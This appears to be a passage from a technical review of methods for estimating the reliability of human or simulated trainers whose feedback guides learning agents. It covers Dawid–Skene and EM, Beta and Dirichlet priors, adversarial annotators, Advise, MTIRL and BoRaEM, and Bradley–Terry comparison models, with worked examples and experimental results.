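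Parisi and colleagues therefore recommend starting EM from the spectral meta-learner's answers. They compared this with starting from the majority vote on 17 real datasets, with 33 machine-learning programs as the trainers. The spectral start gave an equal or higher median accuracy on every dataset. The choice of starting point mattered most where the typical program was barely better than chance. On three such datasets, EM gave poor results when it started from the majority vote.

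When Dawid and Skene published their algorithm, nobody knew when it would converge or whether the answers determined the matrices, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021). Spectral methods later provided guarantees for yes-or-no questions where each trainer has a single reliability. For questions with more options, researchers proved that the joint answers of three trainers at a time can determine the full matrices. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that estimating these three-way patterns takes a great many answers, so researchers developed methods that need only pairs of trainers.

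### Priors on reliability

Bayesian versions of the model start from a prior, a distribution over how plausible each level of reliability is before any answers arrive. This avoids the infinite weights that short records can produce.

The usual prior for a single reliability C is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of imaginary correct and incorrect answers. Beta(6, 4) treats each new trainer as having already given six correct answers and four incorrect ones, for an average of 0.6. Real answers are added to these counts. After three correct answers out of three, the estimate is 9/13, or 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.12. After 90 out of 100, it is 96/110, or 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The prior dominates the estimate after three answers but hardly affects it after 100. Berend and Kontorovich's one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary error correspond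 to a Beta(1, 1) prior.

A confusion matrix needs a Dirichlet distribution as its prior, which adds imaginary counts for every possible answer in each row. Because no count starts at zero, no probability can get stuck at zero.

Priors also affect the sign ambiguity. With a Beta(6, 4) prior on each of the three trainers from the start of this section, the reliabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 are about 2,900 times as plausible as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 before any feedback arrives. The system will choose the first set very confidently, but only because the prior favors trainers who tend to be right. A Beta(1, 1) prior is symmetrical, so it makes the two sets equally plausible.

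*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to the verdicts of two language models that classified how programmers had used AI. Two trainers are too few for agreement to determine reliability. The study also used an anchor and a prior. The anchor was a set of 400 items labelled by people, used to set the initial matrices. The prior was a Dirichlet distribution that gave correct answers an imaginary count of 2.0 and each error 0.5. The estimated reliabilities therefore depend heavily on both.

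In their 2010 paper, Raykar and colleagues put Beta priors on each trainer's two probabilities and trained a classifier at the same time, so that the E-step uses the item's own features, such as measurements from a scan, as well as the trainers' votes. The classifier's prediction replaces p(k), the overall share of each answer, and the trainers' combined answers become the classifier's training data for the next round. But *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) points out that Raykar and colleagues keep only the peak of each trainer's distribution and discard its spread. After three correct answers out of three under a Beta(1, 1) prior, the peak is at 1, which brings back the infinite weight, whereas the average is 0.8.

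Bayesian classifier combination, which Zoubin Ghahramani and Hyun-Chul Kim described in a 2003 report, keeps the whole distribution. It puts Dirichlet priors on the matrices and on the share of each answer. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the exact calculation is intractable, so the method uses Gibbs sampling. It draws a random set of correct answers that fits the current matrices, then random matrices that fit those answers, and repeats this many times. If a trainer's reliability varies widely from draw to draw, the answers are not enough to estimate it precisely. With a symmetrical prior, however, the draws can come from either side of the sign ambiguity, and averaging over both sides would give every trainer an estimated reliability of 0.5.

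The system can learn the imaginary counts from the other trainers instead of relying on guesses. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) addresses Dawid–Skene's tendency to overfit, which means treating chance patterns in a few answers as a trainer's habits. It describes an extreme version in which all trainers share a single matrix, and a preferred compromise in which each trainer has a separate matrix tied to the common one. Wullschleger and colleagues do something similar by learning the average and spread of ability across the whole group. Pooling pulls the estimate for a trainer with few answers towards the group average and lets the estimate for a trainer with many answers depart from it. The drawback is that careless and excellent newcomers both receive average trust for a while.

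### Confidence-weighted updates and adversarial workers

Burke and Klein used Beta distributions in a system that judges questions one at a time. For each question it collects answers from workers, combines them with Bayes' rule and asks more workers until its confidence ω in the result passes a threshold. If the workers run out first, it asks experts, who cost five times as much. It then updates every worker who answered:

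α increases by ω if the worker agreed with the result, and β increases by ω if not.

A contested result therefore changes a worker's record less than a clear one. The ordinary Beta update adds a full 1 every time.

Burke and Klein added up to 40 simulated adversaries to a simulated pool of 40 ordinary workers and five experts. On average, ordinary workers were correct 60% of the time, experts 85% and adversaries 15%. The confidence-weighted method maintained its accuracy until adversaries made up around 35% of the pool. A vote weighted by past agreement with the consensus did worst, falling below the unweighted majority vote when adversaries made up around 30% of the pool.

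This is weaker evidence for confidence weighting than it may appear, because plain maximum likelihood, which uses no prior and no confidence weights, maintained its accuracy equally well. The results of all the probabilistic methods also varied much more from run to run as adversaries were added. With 35% adversaries, the average accuracy in the pool is only about 46%, so the workers' answers alone would favour the wrong side more often than not. The system had a reference point beyond those answers because it knew who the experts were and consulted them when its confidence was low. The experiment did not test the method without experts.

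### Comparisons with majority voting

Wullschleger and colleagues tested these methods on six collections of human labels with known correct answers. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect. "Consensus weights" gives each person one weight, which it repeatedly updates based on that person's agreement with the current consensus. The column of free numbers shows how many values Dawid–Skene has to estimate for each person, which is K(K − 1) for a question with K possible answers.

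| Task | Labels per item | Labels per person | Free numbers per person | Majority vote | Consensus weights | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike animals | 5 | 2,603 | 210 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| Music genres | 4 | 67 | 90 | 69.4 | 79.6 | 77.1 |
| Film reviews | 6 | 137 | 2 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 10 | 34 | 2 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Small photos, many labels | 51 | 200 | 90 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
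| Small photos, few labels | 3 | 201 | 90 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 90.8 |

Dawid–Skene clearly beat the majority vote on the first three tasks, but its lead on the fourth could have been due to chance. With 51 labels per photo, the majority vote was almost always right, so there was no room for improvement. With three labels per photo, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote.

The amount of data per person explains much of this pattern. The people who labelled animals gave about twelve labels for every number in their matrices, enough to show which species each of them confused, and Dawid–Skene beat the simpler weights. The people who labelled music gave fewer labels than their matrices have free numbers, and the simpler weights did better. Ibrahim and colleagues put the minimum at roughly one answer per parameter, or about K² answers from each trainer. The music results suggest that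 it is better to collect comfortably more than that.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, measured the effect of small samples using language models instead of people as judges. Pools of five judges rated summaries, dialogue replies and translations, and Ahn measured how well their combined ratings correlated with human ones. Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain average in all three tasks with 50 items, but better in all three on the full sets, which ranged from 360 to 19,725 items. For summaries, its correlation was 0.514 with 50 items, against 0.518 for the average, and 0.561 with 1,600 items, against 0.543. Spectral weights, which need only one number per judge, beat the average at both sizes but fell behind Dawid–Skene on the full sets. Ahn's method, which uses the low-to-high order of the ratings and so needs fewer numbers per judge, scored higher than all of these.

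The number of votes on each item also matters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated product labelling by annotators, some of them adversarial. With three votes per item, weighting votes by agreement with the consensus gave the same accuracy as an unweighted majority. Each annotator's own vote made up a third of the consensus used to score them, and that consensus was wrong on a fifth of items, so even the adversaries kept a median weight of 1.9, close to the maximum. With seven votes per item, the adversaries' median weight fell to 0.4. Dawid–Skene beat the majority by six to seven percentage points with adversaries present and by 3.0 to 3.5 points without them.

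Simulations in *STABLEVAL* (2026) support the same conclusion. With up to 40% adversarial annotators, Dawid–Skene had the smallest error and majority voting deteriorated sharply, but the methods performed similarly when each item had many labels. However, simulated annotators usually behave as the model assumes, and real ones may not. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses majority voting to combine eleven language models. It cites earlier studies in which voting outperformed Dawid–Skene when there were 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. In that setting, annotators differ little and Dawid–Skene's extra parameters mostly fit noise.

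## How are trainers' reliabilities learned while an agent is still learning?

The methods in the previous section process a finished collection of answers. A learning agent instead receives labels while it acts and has to use them at once, and each label may come from someone the system knows nothing about. But unlike a photo-labelling service, the agent may also receive rewards from its environment.

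Yamagata and colleagues use the task's reward to check the trainers. Guo and colleagues designed MTIRL for tasks where reward is too rare to help, so MTIRL can check trainers only against each other. Most of the other differences between the two systems follow from this one.

### Checking trainers against the agent's experience

Yamagata and colleagues start from Advise but estimate C separately for each trainer instead of taking it as known. They first estimate how reliable a trainer has been about a single action in a single state.

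The latent answer is whether the action is the best one in its state. EM needs a prior probability for this, and Yamagata and colleagues use the probability that the agent's own policy, π_R, gives the action. Suppose a trainer has labelled only one of two possible actions, h⁺ times "right" and h⁻ times "wrong", so that Δ = h⁺ − h⁻. The probabilities that the action is the best one (P₁) or not (P₀) are then

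P₁ ∝ π_R × C^Δ and P₀ ∝ (1 − π_R) × (1 − C)^Δ,

and the new estimate of C is the expected share of correct labels:

C = (P₁ × h⁺ + P₀ × h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻).

With more actions, or labels on several of them, the full Advise formula replaces the powers of C and 1 − C.

Suppose the cup-clearing robot can either grip or turn, and a trainer has called gripping "right" three times and "wrong" once. EM starts at C = 0.5, where labels carry no information, so in the first round P₁ is the agent's probability for gripping. If that is 0.7, each "right" label is correct with probability 0.7 and the "wrong" label with probability 0.3. The new C is (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1)/4 = 0.60. If the agent's probability for gripping is instead 0.3, the same labels give a C of 0.40.

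| | Agent gives gripping 0.7: P₁ | C | Agent gives gripping 0.3: P₁ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |
| Round 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Round 2 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Round 3 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Final values | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The same feedback can make the trainer look reliable or unreliable, depending on what the agent has learned from its environment. If the agent is undecided between the two actions, C stays at 0.5 forever. This is a small case of the sign ambiguity described in the previous section. The labels show that the trainer mostly favours gripping, but only the agent's experience of reward can show whether that counts for or against the trainer.

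The method therefore inherits the agent's mistakes, and the agent's policy can strongly favor a mistaken action. The policy is a rule for exploring, not a measured degree of belief. With the settings Yamagata and colleagues used for Pac-Man, an action is 28 times as probable as another if its estimated value is five points higher, although five points is only half the reward for eating a pellet.

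### From one action to one number per trainer

An estimate from a single action is crude. With just one label, EM runs all the way to C = 1 if the label agrees with an agent that leans towards one of two actions, and to C = 0 if it doesn't. Yamagata and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each trainer. Whenever the agent visits a state and takes an action, the estimate for that pair, C(s,a), moves the average:

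new C = C + α × (C(s,a) − C), with α = λ(s,a) / (λ(s,a) + λ).

Here λ(s,a) is the precision of the new estimate and λ is the precision of the average so far. More precise estimates move the average further. This choice of α minimises the expected squared error if the errors of the new estimate and the average are independent. Independence is doubtful in practice, because an agent that returns to the same state reuses the same labels and much the same policy.

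Nobody can observe the precision of a new estimate, so the method substitutes a rough measure. It adds up the absolute action values in the state and multiplies the total by the number of labels the trainer has given there. Action values start at zero, so a state carries no weight until the agent has learned something about it. This keeps the agent's unlearned values from distorting the estimates of the trainers' reliability. But when the agent knows two states equally well, the measure gives more weight to the one with more reward at stake. Yamagata and colleagues say that the measure works only when the values start at or near zero, and they leave a better one to future work.

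After each update, the precision of the average becomes

new λ = λ(s,a) + 0.98 × λ.

In theory the factor should be 1, giving every past estimate its full weight, but α would then keep shrinking until the average hardly moved, even if a trainer had become tired or had started to lie. With a factor of 0.98 and equally precise estimates, λ settles at 50 times the precision of a single estimate. Each new estimate then moves the average about 2% of the way towards the new value, so old behaviour gradually loses its influence.

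To choose an action, the agent calculates the policy implied by each trainer using that trainer's own C, then multiplies all these policies and π_R together. This is the same weighted vote used when reliabilities are known, but with running estimates in place of the true values.

This scheme estimates each trainer's C from that trainer's labels and the agent's policy, which comes from environment reward. It does not compare trainers with each other, so even if most of them lie, they would not outvote the honest ones, provided the agent can learn enough from reward to tell them apart.

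### Eight simulated trainers in Pac-Man

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on the same 5 × 5 Pac-Man game Griffith and colleagues used for Advise. The agent earned 500 points for clearing the board and 10 for each pellet, and lost 500 for being caught by the ghost and 1 for each time step. The trainers were again programs. The researchers first trained an agent for 10,000 games, until it always won, and treated its preferred action in each state as the correct answer. Each simulated trainer commented on 20% of moves and agreed with that answer with probability C.

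In the main experiment, eight trainers had reliabilities spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Averaged over 200 repetitions of 2,000 games, all eight estimates converged on the true values. The agent collected more reward than either an agent that learned without trainers or one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer.

In further tests with a single trainer, the agent learned faster the further C was from 0.5, in either direction. A trainer at 0.2 was almost as useful as one at 0.8, as expected from their equal and opposite weights. The damage described earlier from a wrong fixed value appeared when the researchers switched off the estimation and assumed C = 0.8 for trainers whose true reliability was different.

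These results show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, and the experiment satisfied nearly all of them. The trainers' errors were independent and equally likely in every state. The program that supplied the correct answers had learned from the same reward as the agent, so the trainers' feedback was based on the same goal as the reward.

An earlier version of the method ran on real data, with sensors rather than people as trainers. In *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, an agent on a wristband chooses between calculating simple, low-power measurements and more accurate ones that drain the battery. Its trainers are a motion detector and a depth camera elsewhere in the house. Each gives positive or negative feedback on the choice by comparing the wristband's prediction of what the wearer is doing with its own.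 The estimated reliability of both sensors rose during training, although nothing in the set-up made them more accurate. It rose because the agent learned more about the task and so agreed with them more often, as in the worked example.

The worked example also points to a problem with the method. The agent is least able to tell good trainers from bad ones early on, before it has learned much from reward, which is also when trainers are most valuable. Guo and colleagues raise this objection against AC-Teach, an earlier system that filters advice by comparing it with the agent's action values. They argue that this check will not work well where reward is very rare.

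### Estimating everything together and choosing what to ask

In 2025, Erskine and colleagues replaced the two-step estimate with a joint one. Their system keeps a Beta distribution for each trainer's C and the probability that each action is the best in its state, and it updates the two in turn until they stop changing. The agent's policy is still the prior for the actions, but the system now estimates each trainer's C by comparing their labels with the policy and the other trainers' labels combined, so agreement among trainers also counts as evidence.

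The Beta distribution also allows a prior on trainers' reliability. In the published experiments, every trainer started at Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.9 and carries as much weight as 100 labels. This prior makes an agent trust its trainers from the first move, which eases the problem of early learning, but its influence fades slowly. Even if the system knew which labels were correct, a trainer with C = 0.3 would have to give about 200 of them before the average estimate fell to 0.5. Until then, the system would follow advice that it should reverse.

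In Pac-Man, agents that estimated C did well whether its true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The best result came from an agent that correctly assumed C was 0.8 instead of estimating it. Estimating C helps when the trainers' reliability is unknown, but agents learn somewhat more slowly than they would if they knew it.

Erskine and colleagues also let the agent choose its questions. After each game, the agent estimates the probability that each action it took was the best available, then asks the trainers about the actions it is least sure of. In a game with four possible actions, uncertainty is greatest at a probability of 25%, where the agent has no preference. Choosing questions this way helped most where success depended on a few critical moves. In the hardest of four frozen-lake mazes, it raised a score for speed of learning to 26.4, from 19.1 with randomly chosen questions. In an open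 taxi game with many good routes, the two methods scored almost the same, at 209.2 and 209.8.

The most realistic test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some preclinical trials. The agent chose insulin doses for three virtual patients, with feedback from five simulated trainers whose reliabilities ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Random questions | Questions about uncertain actions |
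|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

The figures are the share of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the target range. They are good evidence that feedback from a mixed group can help on a hard task. They are weaker evidence that estimating reliability helps, because no agent in this test received the same feedback without estimating the trainers' reliability.

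Choosing uncertain actions may also make it harder to learn how reliable the trainers are. When the agent has no opinion about an action, it learns a good deal about the action from a trainer's label but little about the trainer, as the 50–50 case in the worked example shows. A system that asked only about such actions would have to rely more on its prior, or on agreement among the trainers, to find out whom to believe.

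### MTIRL: trust without a reward

In MTIRL, the agent gets no reward from its environment. The trainers say whether each action was the best one available, and the system combines their labels into a single verdict, which it uses as the reward. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers are better than chance, because the system has no other basis for deciding who is right when trainers disagree.

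The trust scores come from subjective logic, a formalism developed by Audun Jøsang that divides an opinion about somebody into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If a trainer has collected α units of favourable evidence and β units of unfavourable evidence, then

belief = α/(α + β + 2), disbelief = β/(α + β + 2), uncertainty u = 2/(α + β + 2).

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. Trust is belief plus half of the uncertainty, or (α + 1)/(α + β + 2). This is the familiar mean of a Beta distribution that started at Beta(1, 1). Subjective logic adds a separate measure of uncertainty, u. A new trainer with no evidence and a trainer with 49 units of evidence for and 49 against both have a trust of 0.5, but u is 1 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

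MTIRL uses this figure to move between two ways of combining labels:

P("right") = (1 − ū) × P_Bayes + ū × P_vote,

where ū is the average uncertainty of the trainers who answered, P_Bayes is the result of Bayes' rule and P_vote is the trust-weighted vote. At the very beginning ū is 1 and everyone has the same trust, so the verdict is a plain majority vote. As evidence builds up, Bayes' rule takes over.

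A vote comes first because Bayes' rule amplifies errors in the trust scores. In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Advisor Sequential Decision-Making Without Ground Truth*, Guo (2023) tested weighted voting and Bayes' rule with trust scores that ranged from random numbers to the true reliabilities. Weighted voting generally did better when the scores were close to random, and Bayes' rule did better when they were close to the true values.

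In the earlier example, a trainer with reliability 0.9 said "right" and two with reliability 0.6 said "wrong". Bayes' rule gave 80% for "right" and the weighted vote gave 43%. If each trainer has an uncertainty of 0.2, the blend gives 72.6%. The system's verdict is therefore "right", with a confidence of 72.6% − 27.4%, or about 0.45.

It then scales its updates by that confidence, as Burke and Klein's system does. The trainer who agreed with the verdict gains 0.45 units of favourable evidence, and the other two gain 0.45 units of unfavourable evidence.

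Anyone who builds the system from the 2022 paper should know that three of its formulas contain misprints. Equations 7 and 8, which supply the likelihoods for Bayes' rule, pair every trainer who said "right" with every trainer who said "wrong" and multiply over all the pairs. Each trainer should enter only once:

P(labels | "right" is correct) = product of trust over those who said "right" × product of (1 − trust) over those who said "wrong",

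and the other way round for "wrong". In the example above, the printed version would give odds of 36 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Equation 10, for the weighted vote in favour of "wrong", adds up the trust of the trainers who said "right". It should add up the trust of those who said "wrong". Guo prints all of these correctly in the thesis.

### How trust can confirm itself

MTIRL scores its trainers against verdicts that depend on the trainers' own scores. If an early verdict is wrong, trainers who were right lose trust and those who were wrong gain it, which makes another wrong verdict more likely. Guo warns that incorrect updates can affect later decisions in this way, and gives this as the reason for scaling updates by confidence.

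MTIRL's accuracy can depend heavily on luck, as the example of the five people judging the cup-clearing robot shows. With the corrected formulas and the six moves in their original order, MTIRL gets every verdict right, including those on the dropped cup and the swing at the glasses, where the plain majority was wrong. The majority happened to be right about the early moves, so by the time the robot dropped the cup, Ruth and Sara had enough trust to outweigh the other three.

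Now suppose the robot first drops the cup and swings at the glasses, then makes the other four moves. Everyone gives the same answers as before.

| | Final trust, original order | Final trust, the two bad moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth (always correct) | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Ned (noisy) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Carla (always says "right") | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Ivo (always reversed) | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Sara (lies about the glasses) | 0.72 | 0.64 |

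In the second order, the system approves both bad moves and ends up trusting Carla, who never looked at the robot, more than anyone else. It approves both moves again when it recomputes the verdicts with the final trust scores. The confidence values are small, so a long run of easier moves could still restore trust in Ruth. But if the mistaken group keeps winning, trust in its members will rise along with the system's confidence, with no sign inside the system that anything is wrong.

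*Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (2022) proves that a weighted vote with uncertain trust scores is as accurate as one with the true reliabilities, as long as the estimates are unbiased. Self-confirming scores are biased towards whichever side won the early verdicts, and better arithmetic cannot remove this risk. The paper also finds that overestimating someone's reliability usually does more harm than underestimating it, which favours cautious updates.

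### What the MTIRL experiments found

The first experiment is the simulation described earlier, in which about five of 50 trainers answered each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Guo and colleagues compared their blend with Bayes' rule, the weighted vote and the plain majority vote, at six levels of spread between trainers and 50 levels of average reliability. Of the 900 statistical comparisons, 487 showed a significant difference. They took this as support for the blend, but the other 413 showed no detectable difference between methods. Plain voting narrowly won when trainers were equally reliable, which makes sense because differences in their trust scores could then only reflect chance.

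Guo later reran the experiment with 1,000 repetitions per setting instead of 100. The table shows the share of correct verdicts, averaged over all reliability levels from 0.51 to 1. All three methods use the same confidence-scaled trust scores.

| Standard deviation of trainers' reliabilities | Blend | Bayes' rule alone | Weighted vote alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% | 75.4% | 82.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 77.0% | 83.6% |
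| 0.2 | 87.3% | 80.4% | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 89.6% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| 0.4 | 90.1% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 89.7% | 81.9% | 82.6% |

The blend clearly performs best once trainers differ substantially. Bayes' rule alone performed worst at every level of spread, although in the 2022 experiment it beat voting when trainers differed a lot. Its results also varied far more between repetitions than those of the other two methods. Self-confirming trust would produce this pattern because some runs would start badly and never recover, but the thesis does not test that explanation directly.

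The thesis also isolates the effect of scaling updates by confidence. The blend was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate with the ordinary update, which adds a full 1 after every verdict. The benefit of scaling is therefore modest but consistent, and this comparison is cleaner evidence for it than Burke and Klein's experiment.

No setting had an average reliability below 0.5. Guo explains that without known answers or prior information, trainers with reliability below 0.5 can distort the trust scores. The results therefore show how well the method works when the reliable-majority assumption holds on average, but not when it fails.

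In the second experiment, an agent learned to cross a 10 × 10 grid without falling off a cliff, and its only reward came from five simulated trainers. Asking about every step would exhaust real people, so MTIRL stores the trainers' labels for each action in each state. When the agent repeats an action, the system recalculates the verdict with its current trust scores and asks the trainers again with probability 1 minus its confidence in that verdict. At a confidence of 0.9, there is a 10% chance that it asks again. It adds any new labels to the old ones.

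Guo and colleagues compared this with a version that never asked twice and one that asked every time. Re-asking doubtful items brought the agent closest to the best policy when average reliability was between 0.55 and 0.9, though only 38 of 100 comparisons were significant. Asking every time took around ten times as many questions and did no better, because new labels could overturn a correct verdict. The version that never asked twice often trapped the agent in a loop after one bad verdict, and it needed almost twice as many training steps when average reliability was below 0.8.

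At an average reliability of 0.7, the agent learned the best action in about 90% of states, compared with about 70% for a single trainer. Much of that gain probably comes simply from having five trainers. A majority vote of five independent trainers, each with a reliability of 0.7, would be correct 84% of the time, and the grid experiment did not include a plain majority vote as a baseline.

Re-asking also probably works better with simulated trainers than with people. A simulated trainer that gives a wrong label draws a new answer the next time and may well get it right, but a person will probably repeat the mistake, and MTIRL, like Advise, would count the repetition as further evidence. The thesis fixes a related problem, in which the system counts old labels twice. The revised version removes the evidence from the earlier verdict before it updates trust with the enlarged set of labels.

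### Paying for answers, and being misled by them

*MADDM* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2023) applies the same trust scores and blend to decisions such as loans, where mistakes and opinions both cost money. The system has 30 advisers in place of trainers. It consults them one at a time and stops when the next opinion would cost more than it is expected to contribute. To choose whom to ask, it draws a trust value at random from each adviser's Beta distribution. This keeps it from settling too early on a few advisers, because those with short records are sometimes chosen.

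It earned more on average than two rival methods that used EM. Of 600 comparisons, 527 were significant, including comparisons with a method that used no trust scores. That method picked three advisers at random and followed the majority. When average accuracy was low, it beat every system that tried to learn whom to trust. Random voting has no trust model, and Guo and colleagues explain that malicious advisers can easily mislead such a model in these conditions and, once trusted, sabotage later decisions.

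When the system chooses which advisers to consult, self-confirming errors in its trust estimates become harder to correct. It seldom consults an adviser whose trust has fallen below 0.5, because that adviser's expected contribution is negative. An adviser who lost trust through the system's mistake therefore has few chances to regain it.

A partial remedy was to consult all 30 advisers on the first ten decisions, before any trust scores could do much harm. In the setting with cheaper decisions, this raised the average profit from 5.2 to 7.1 and made it much less variable, but it wasted money when the advisers were good anyway. Guo and colleagues mention three other remedies: including some decisions with known answers, involving a few advisers known to be accurate, or using prior information about the advisers. All three are anchors, which they had ruled out in their own problem statement.

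### What each system takes as its anchor

Suppose three trainers all have C = 0.2. MTIRL starts with a majority vote, which would be correct only about 10% of the time. It would soon rate all three as reliable and teach the agent to do the opposite of what it should. The method of Yamagata and colleagues would use the reward to estimate that all three are usually wrong, and would reverse their labels.

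That makes environment reward the stronger anchor, but it also means that the reward defines what counts as correct. Suppose the designer of the cup-clearing robot rewards it for putting cups in the sink but forgets to penalise broken glasses, and the fastest route to the sink breaks some. Ruth calls that route "wrong", so her estimated reliability would fall each time the agent earned reward by taking it. The estimate for Sara, who lies about this move, would rise. People often add human feedback because they do not trust the reward they have written, and relying on it then favours the trainers who share its mistake. Yamagata and colleagues recognise that a low reliability estimate can point to a fault in the reward as well as in the trainer.

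Neither system was tested with a group of real people in these experiments. Apart from the two household sensors, the trainers in the reinforcement learning tests were programs that made independent errors at a fixed rate. Both systems also give each person a single reliability, which hides Sara's one dangerous lie. Estimating C separately for groups of states, as Yamagata and colleagues suggest, would help detect it but would leave fewer labels for each estimate.

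Both methods are also hard to scale because they count labels for each action in each state. This works on a board with 25 or 100 squares, where the agent keeps returning to the same positions. For the diabetes test, Erskine and colleagues had to divide blood glucose into six ranges and insulin into six doses. A robot with a camera, or a program that writes text, almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so most of its counts would stay at zero or one. Hosseini and colleagues avoid these counts by jointly learning a reward model and how far to trust each trainer. The reward model can apply what it learns from one comparison to situations that no trainer has judged.

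## How does reliability estimation work when trainers compare two options?

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns comparisons into scores, has no term for the person who answered. It allows for mistakes and predicts more of them when two clips have similar scores, where choosing the worse clip is also less serious. To add reliability to the formula, researchers have to decide how an unreliable trainer's mistakes differ from this pattern. They have mostly used two models, which suit different kinds of trainers.

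### Slips and blurred differences

Let Δ be clip A's score minus clip B's, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) be the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that a trainer prefers A. In the error-channel model, a trainer reaches a judgement in the ordinary way, then reports it with probability q and reports the opposite otherwise:

P(A preferred) = q × σ(Δ) + (1 − q) × σ(−Δ).

*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) used this model for Crowd-BT. A trainer with q = 1 follows Bradley–Terry exactly, one with q = 0.5 answers at random, and one with q = 0 reverses every judgement. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which in effect set q = 0.95 for every trainer.

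In the scaled model, a coefficient β for each trainer multiplies the score difference:

P(A preferred) = σ(β × Δ).

Here β = 1 gives the ordinary formula, β = 0 gives random answers, and a negative β gives reversed ones. Researchers often call β the trainer's rationality.

The table shows how often three trainers would choose the worse clip. With q = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the two unreliable trainers are equally accurate when the better clip leads by two points.

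| Lead of the better clip | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Error channel, q = 0.8 | Scaled, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 43% | 44% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 20% | 0.7% |

Under the scaled model, a trainer makes most mistakes on close pairs and almost none on easy ones, whereas under the error channel the trainer still gets one easy pair in five wrong. The error channel therefore suits someone who presses the wrong key or forgets which clip was on the left, and the scaled model suits someone who cannot see small differences. Close pairs alone are not enough to distinguish these two people, because when Δ is small both formulas are approximately straight lines through one half, with a slope proportional to 2q − 1 for the error channel and to β for the scaled model.

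The choice between the scaled model and the error channel also affects how much the reward model learns from a surprising answer. Suppose the reward model scores clip A six points above clip B, and a trainer chooses B. With the values in the table, this answer pushes A's lead down about 65 times as strongly under the scaled model as under the error channel, which treats the answer as a probable slip. The error channel therefore protects the scores from careless clicks, but if the reward model is wrong about the pair, it also discounts the honest answers that could correct the mistake.

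Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, combined the error channel with EM. Each pair has one latent true order, and each annotator has a "probability of flipping" it. The model also predicts the order from the items' attributes, and this prediction counts as one more vote. If the attributes put A one point ahead, the odds for A start at about 2.7 to 1. If two annotators with flipping probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 both choose B, the odds become 2.7 × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6), or 0.45 to 1, which is a probability of 31%. In an extended version, the flipping probability varies with the pair, so an annotator can be more reliable on some pairs than on others. This makes the error channel more like the scaled model, but there is more to estimate.

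### Why only the ratios of β matter

If we double every score and halve every β in the scaled model, every product β × Δ stays the same, and so do the predicted answers. We therefore cannot tell from the comparisons how rational any trainer is in absolute terms.

Comparisons between two options can show how rational trainers are relative to each other. Suppose one trainer prefers A to B 88% of the time and another 73% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first trainer's rationality coefficient, β, is twice the second's. The comparisons determine only this ratio, because coefficients of 1 and 0.5 with A leading by two points predict the same choices as coefficients of 2 and 1 with A leading by one point. In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) estimate these ratios together with the shared scores, which they call utilities, without test questions.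 In their experiments, trainers compared actions and agents used the learned utilities as rewards. They report that this method performed better than the usual assumption that all trainers are equally rational.

That assumption can do harm even when it leaves the order of the scores correct. Suppose clearing a cup is worth six points more than standing still, and turning towards the sink one point more. One trainer follows Bradley–Terry exactly, another answers at random, and each judges half of the comparisons with standing still. Clearing the cup wins about 75% of its comparisons, and turning wins about 62%. A model that treats the trainers as equally reliable would estimate the differences as 1.1 points and 0.47 points. Clearing the cup still scores highest, but three turns are now worth more than one cleared cup, so an agent that adds up its rewards could learn to keep turning instead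 of clearing cups.

Ratios also don't determine the overall sign. Reversing the signs of all scores and all coefficients gives the same predicted answers, as it did for labels. In the error channel, reversing the signs of the scores and replacing every q with 1 − q has the same effect.

### BoRaEM: fitting scores and coefficients together

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the scaled model with an EM algorithm called BoRaEM, which ranks a fixed collection of items from comparisons by many workers. Every item has a score r and every worker a β between −1 and 1. According to the paper, Crowd-BT needs questions with known answers to set each worker's starting reliability, whereas BoRaEM starts every worker at 0.8.

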